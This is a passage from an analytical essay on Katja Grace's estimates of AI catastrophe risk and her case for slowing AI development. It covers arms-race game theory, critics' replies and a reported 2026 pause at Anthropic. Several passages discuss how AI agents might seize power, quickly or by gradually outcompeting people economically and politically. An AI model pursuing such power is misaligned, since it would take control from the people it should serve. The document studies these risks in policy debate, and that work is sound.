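Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer her essay point by point. They think earlier work already addresses some of her objections, and that others don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for risk. They also expect that current alignment methods won't be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Even if slightly superhuman systems do better by cooperating, they argue, a single system will eventually be capable enough to seize power.

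How convincing this is depends on whether the rest of the world keeps up. A system that could take over the world of 2022 might fail against people with better AI tools and more experience of controlling AI. When a Hear This Idea host made a similar point, Grace said it wasn't necessarily a long-term solution, but she thought it could be good enough if people could find another in the next round.

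### How firm the number is

In the talk, Grace warned that her concepts were vague and that few people had tested the argument. She said she had probably also committed the "multiple stage fallacy", the mistake of breaking an outcome into many steps and multiplying their probabilities without enough care. Five steps at 80 percent each give only 33 percent, so being slightly too doubtful about each step, or forgetting another route to the same outcome, makes the total much too low. She guessed that her own calculation was fine but acknowledged that people disagree about this.

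The arguments may be biased in the other direction. Grace thinks most of the people who collected them wanted to explain why AI is risky more than to check whether it might be safe. Her own bias is probably the opposite, since she would rather find that everything is fine. She also counts something as a catastrophe only if people seem likely to die or lose everything soon. Some listeners had asked whether a world where bad AI systems exist but haven't won is really safe. Grace thought the question was reasonable but didn't want to count every world without a guarantee of lasting safety as a catastrophe. Counting those worlds would raise her estimate.

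Her other estimates vary a good deal. At New Year 2023 she told van der Merwe and Stafforini that her "cached" answer was 7 percent, from an earlier attempt to put numbers on the arguments. When she just guessed, she got between 7 and 10 percent, but worried she had anchored on her earlier answer. She also trusted herself less on this question than on other forecasts because of the high stakes and the social pressure to hold certain views.

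Some time after the talk, she gave another set of numbers in an interview published as *AI Probability Trees*. She put a 50 percent chance on AI tools being able to run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff by 2040. If so, she thought it 70 percent likely that AI agents would control most AI resources, 90 percent likely that they would then achieve their goals, and 50 percent likely that most of those resources would go to bad goals. There was also a 25 percent chance of policy delaying AI by ten years, which would remove 30 percent of the danger:

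0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.3) ≈ 15%

Grace first put the chance of bad goals at 25 percent, then raised it to 50 percent because the results seemed too low. Her first figure would have given an answer of about 7 percent instead of 15 percent. Because she adjusted an input to get a more plausible result, the 15 percent isn't independent support for her earlier estimate.

In June 2023 she told Hear This Idea that her last calculation had come to about 19 percent and that she would "maybe go upwards since then". She said the increase might just be "visceral fear" from looking at what people do on Twitter. In her estimates she had usually assumed that people would try to make things go well, but she had begun to wonder how many would cause destruction because they found it entertaining. She was also surprised that many people took years to move on from basic masks during the pandemic,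 when she would have expected everyone to be wearing very good ones within days.

These estimates range from 7 percent to 19 percent or more, and Grace gave all the dated ones within about six months. The arguments hardly changed in that time, and she said at New Year that her views had changed "embarrassingly little" since 2009, although AI's progress had made her more worried. The exact number therefore shouldn't be given much weight, but all of her estimates are far too high to ignore and well below the near-certainty of the most pessimistic people in the field.

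### Her case in 2026

The catastrophe Grace describes could happen gradually. In the *AI Probability Trees* interview, she gave at most a 10 percent chance of a very fast takeover. If that didn't happen, she thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that AI agents much smarter than people would eventually hold all the power. They might gain it without breaking any laws, by being good at their work, getting paid for it and making more and more of the decisions. For example, a company might dislike the way its AI system handles marketing but have to keep it because its competitors use one too.

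Grace (2026) applies this idea to jobs in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*. She thinks mass unemployment and extinction usually have the same cause, though many people treat the first as a realistic worry and the second as science fiction. That cause is people losing resources and influence to more capable agents with different goals. People normally get what they want by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and AI could outcompete them at all of these. An AI that kills everyone on purpose would be an extreme case.

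Grace thinks losing jobs alone would be an "excruciating upheaval" but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. She argues that it wouldn't happen alone, because if AI is so capable that nobody will pay a person to work, people are unlikely to remain better than AI at political strategy or persuasion. She allows that people could lose their jobs and still survive if AI systems really cared about them. Extinction could also happen without unemployment if one extremely capable system decided to exterminate everyone.

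The argument is stronger on loss of power than on extinction. People could lose their influence and still survive unless the AI systems also took what people need to live, and Grace doesn't explain how that would happen. She also says less about ownership than she did in 2023, when she lowered her estimate partly because people might own the AI systems and keep what the systems earned. Owners could still receive an income after their own labour had lost its value, but they would depend on keeping control of systems that were better than them at business and politics.

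Ben Bradford's 39-minute podcast episode on her case came out at about the same time. Texas Public Radio listed the AI episode of his series as "Let's Design the AI That Kills Us All" and said it would explain why credible organisations consider AI an existential risk. Grace had earlier given a much longer interview to DS Pod, *Checking the Doom Temperature*. The hosts had always been somewhat sceptical of AI doom, but wrote afterwards that there was a plausible path to it.

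Grace gave no probability in her April essay or her May post about the podcast. Her most recent dated estimate, from June 2023, was 19 percent or perhaps more.

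## Why she argues for slowing AI down

Grace thinks anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe near her own 19 percent should at least consider not building the dangerous systems, or building them later. She is less sure about particular proposals. In December 2022 she wrote that she "could go either way" on whether any near-term attempt to slow AI was a good idea, though she leaned towards yes. She complained that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea with very little thought.

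When Grace spoke to Trazzi in September 2022, she was preparing to answer Scott Alexander, who had given three reasons not to try to slow AI down. He argued that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless builders would finish first. He also argued that coordinating the whole world looked extremely hard, and that campaigning for delay would make enemies of AI developers, many of whom are friends of the people working on AI safety. Grace (2022) replied to these and many other objections in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*.

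### What delay would buy, and how to get it

Grace told Hear This Idea in June 2023 that more time helps even without a plan for using it, because somebody may find a way to avoid disaster. People already working on AI safety would get further. Slower progress also makes it less likely that one company or AI system suddenly pulls far ahead, and gives everyone more time to notice warning signs. She acknowledged that the extra time might not help if a very fast intelligence explosion would doom everyone anyway.

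Grace argues that even a short delay can help. A one-year delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that time has to be spent on something useful for the delay to be worthwhile. Public opinion and relations between governments can also change a lot in a year.

Grace mostly has ordinary measures in mind when she talks about slowing down AI, though she suspects the phrase makes people think of terrorism or an impossibly perfect global treaty. Researchers can choose other work, and funders can move money from building bigger models to understanding existing ones. Companies can agree in advance on when they would stop. Governments can limit the supply of computing hardware, and journals can hold back dangerous details, as the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged for nuclear research in the 1940s. People can also act alike without a formal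 agreement. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, because hardly anyone wants to. If advanced AI is bad for whoever builds it, good information might bring about much of the slowdown.

She also argues that valuable technologies can be held back, citing nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have avoided human cloning and genetic modification of people without an explicit agreement to do so, although genetic modification might make them more competitive.

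When the Hear This Idea hosts asked whether anyone had slowed a technology that was actually dangerous, Grace gave the example of the Asilomar conference of the 1970s. Biologists had been putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, when someone realised that the result might spread from person to person. Some scientists called for a moratorium and got one, though many of their colleagues opposed it. The conference then sorted experiments by danger, set rules for each class and, as Grace recalls, banned the most dangerous ones. She isn't sure how dangerous the work was.

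These cases show that restraint is common, but AI may be harder to restrain. Several of the cases come from medicine, where regulators could already forbid a trial. Grace said it is probably easier to slow a technology before people stand to make a lot of money from it the following year, and the largest AI companies are well past that point.

Perhaps her strongest point is that people judge delay and technical work by different standards. She says people worried about AI spent about fifteen years trying to design a superintelligent system good enough to trust with the world, and huge technical obstacles only made them try harder. But when somebody suggested persuading people not to build the dangerous version, they gave up because coordination is difficult. She compares them to a friend who says they want to go to the beach but keeps mentioning the wind and a package that is due later. Grace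 doesn't think coordination is obviously harder than the technical problem. Her argument is a good reason to judge both plans by the same standard, but it doesn't show that delay would meet it.

### Racing for a prize that may kill the winner

In a classic arms race, each side does best by building weapons whatever the other side does. Grace told Trazzi that this isn't true "if you get killed in the end". Her essay illustrates this with a two-player game that uses made-up numbers. Each player chooses whether to build, and building uses up one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In the AI versions, if either player builds, there is also a chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units. The table gives one player's average result.

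| You / your rival | No chance of catastrophe | 50% chance | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass / pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build / pass | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Pass / build | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build / build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Building is always better if there is no chance of catastrophe, and not building is always better if catastrophe is certain. If the chance is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both choose not to build, while two who don't will both build.

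The same game can be worked out for any probability of catastrophe, p. Building against a rival who passes gives an expected payoff of 9 − 20p, which is better than passing if p is below 45 percent. Building against a rival who builds gives −1 − 10p, which is better than passing if p is below 90 percent. At Grace's own probability of 19 percent, building is therefore the better choice in this game whatever the rival does.

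She says the real thresholds would be different, partly because extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. Suppose the risk is 19 percent and losing to a rival is still a loss of ten units. If extinction is a loss of more than about 37 units, nobody should start building alone. But a rival who is already building creates the risk anyway, so joining in is still the better choice unless it makes catastrophe more likely. If extinction is a loss of 100 units, an extra eight percentage points of risk would be enough to make staying out better.

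Grace's conclusion therefore depends on beliefs about rivals as well as about risk. If the risk is moderate, her conclusion holds only if rivals might also hold back or if one side's speed adds noticeably to the danger. It is also stronger if one side's caution makes the other safer.

She explores that last possibility in a more detailed model, where each side divides its effort between safety and speed and benefits from part of the other's safety work. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The best choice is still to put all effort into safety, even though this cuts the chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, because half of the safety work carries over to the rival. Grace's friends had pointed out that a rival might not use that work. She wrote that the models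 "probably aren't very good", and claimed only that the best speed is much less obvious than people assume.

The arms race argument also depends on how much a side loses by coming second, and Alexander has questioned that part of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. America's enemies had nothing comparable when it invented nuclear weapons, but they had slightly worse planes when it invented stealth bombers. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber except in extreme scenarios, such as a takeoff so fast that a six-month lead becomes decisive overnight.

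In her 2023 article for TIME, Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because Bob, who would be less careful, might do so. She wrote that researchers and investors may care a lot whether Meta beats Microsoft, but most people have little reason to. Sigal Samuel's Vox piece that year took its title from Grace's objection to the arms race idea, and *Media* also lists Samuel's article "The case for slowing down AI".

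In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts the usual reply that companies are racing, but says this doesn't show that racing is in their interest. She compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify risks to everyone else and to argue that rivals will never agree to stop.

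### The pause letter and the case against delay

Grace signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. She told Hear This Idea that even a failed letter could help the next attempt if it got enough attention. Once the letter existed, she only had to decide whether she wanted it to have more support. She also thought people who want something far outside the usual range of debate should ask for roughly what they want, because small requests may never shift that range.

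One objection was that a pause would let other companies catch up with the leader, whereas a leader with a bigger lead might feel less pressure and stop voluntarily just before its systems became dangerous. Grace doubted that a company about to gain enormous power would choose that moment well, or stop for long. She thought a successful six-month pause could easily last longer than any pause a company would take on its own at that point, and that it would make a more substantial pause easier to get.

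The hosts also worried that early calls for a pause would use up public trust if nothing terrible followed. Grace thought such calls could gain trust as well as lose it. She expected AI to keep looking scary, so people who had called for caution would probably look right and have more influence next time.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, responded to her essay by arguing that chips and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back, so whoever starts again could jump straight to a much more capable system. That could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Grace had heard similar arguments, and agreed that slowing the visible results of AI without slowing the underlying progress could make things worse. Her essay treats the general case for going fast now as plausible but unproven. Some of the measures she lists, such as limiting computing hardware, would slow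 the underlying progress too. Shah's objection applies more strongly to a pause on large training runs alone.

Shah also expected that slowing AI down would slow careful developers the most. For example, the public might demand limits that apply to companies with safety teams, while others avoid them by saying they only build powerful tools. Grace answers that if nobody knows how to make the system safe, a careful developer's good intentions won't stop it from killing people. This answer works well against someone who is sure of disaster, but it is weaker if careful companies can build much safer systems, because a rule that slows only them could then raise the risk.

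Grace doubts that pushing for caution would alienate AI developers, because many of them also see a serious risk and presumably don't want to destroy the world. She objects to calling such a push a betrayal. Even if developers did see it that way, people outside the AI safety community could still push for caution.

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed with many of her points but thought she had grouped very different measures together. He would define slowing AI as reducing the rate at which the world's peak or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. By that definition, raising the alarm or agreeing on best practices may not slow AI at all. He also said people were already doing many of the things on her list. He thought much of her essay defended AI policy in general rather than slowing AI. This seems right, and it makes her examples of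 ordinary restraint weaker evidence that people can slow AI itself. Grace's essay had defined slowing AI more broadly, to include moving effort to safer work and halting some research until it was safe. By June 2023 she was drawing a distinction similar to Brundage's, between delaying training runs and delaying releases.

### Anthropic's delay in 2026

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace asked why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei couldn't arrange a mutual pause. All four run AI companies and say the technology could be extremely dangerous. She acknowledged they would also need China's leader, and asked whether none of them had his phone number. "I don't feel like they are bringing their A game to this," she wrote.

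By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios also described a growing view among the companies that AI may soon need to slow down, but that none of them can risk doing it alone.

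Anthropic delayed some work on its own in November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei, its chief executive, put off the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted it and that six weeks was "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

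The delay supports Grace's claim that competition doesn't make restraint impossible, especially since no accident forced Anthropic to delay. But it was short, and it wasn't the mutual pause she had asked about. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he and his colleagues think such a slowdown would probably require international coordination.

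Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important AI company leaders of the danger would bring "a decent slow-down", though she admitted she had little evidence. Amodei's views cast some doubt on that guess. He takes the risk seriously enough to delay a model, but Lifland quotes him calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He opposes a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. He does support legislation to control the pace, and the principles Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* include a speed limit on AI improving itself.

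Grace doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Anthropic's delay. In 2023, though, she suggested what she called "a wild proposal", in which the United States would slow down a lot without waiting for China. She thought China might see this as a sign that Americans really feared the technology, believable because it required a sacrifice. Lifland and his colleagues now recommend something similar. They want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.
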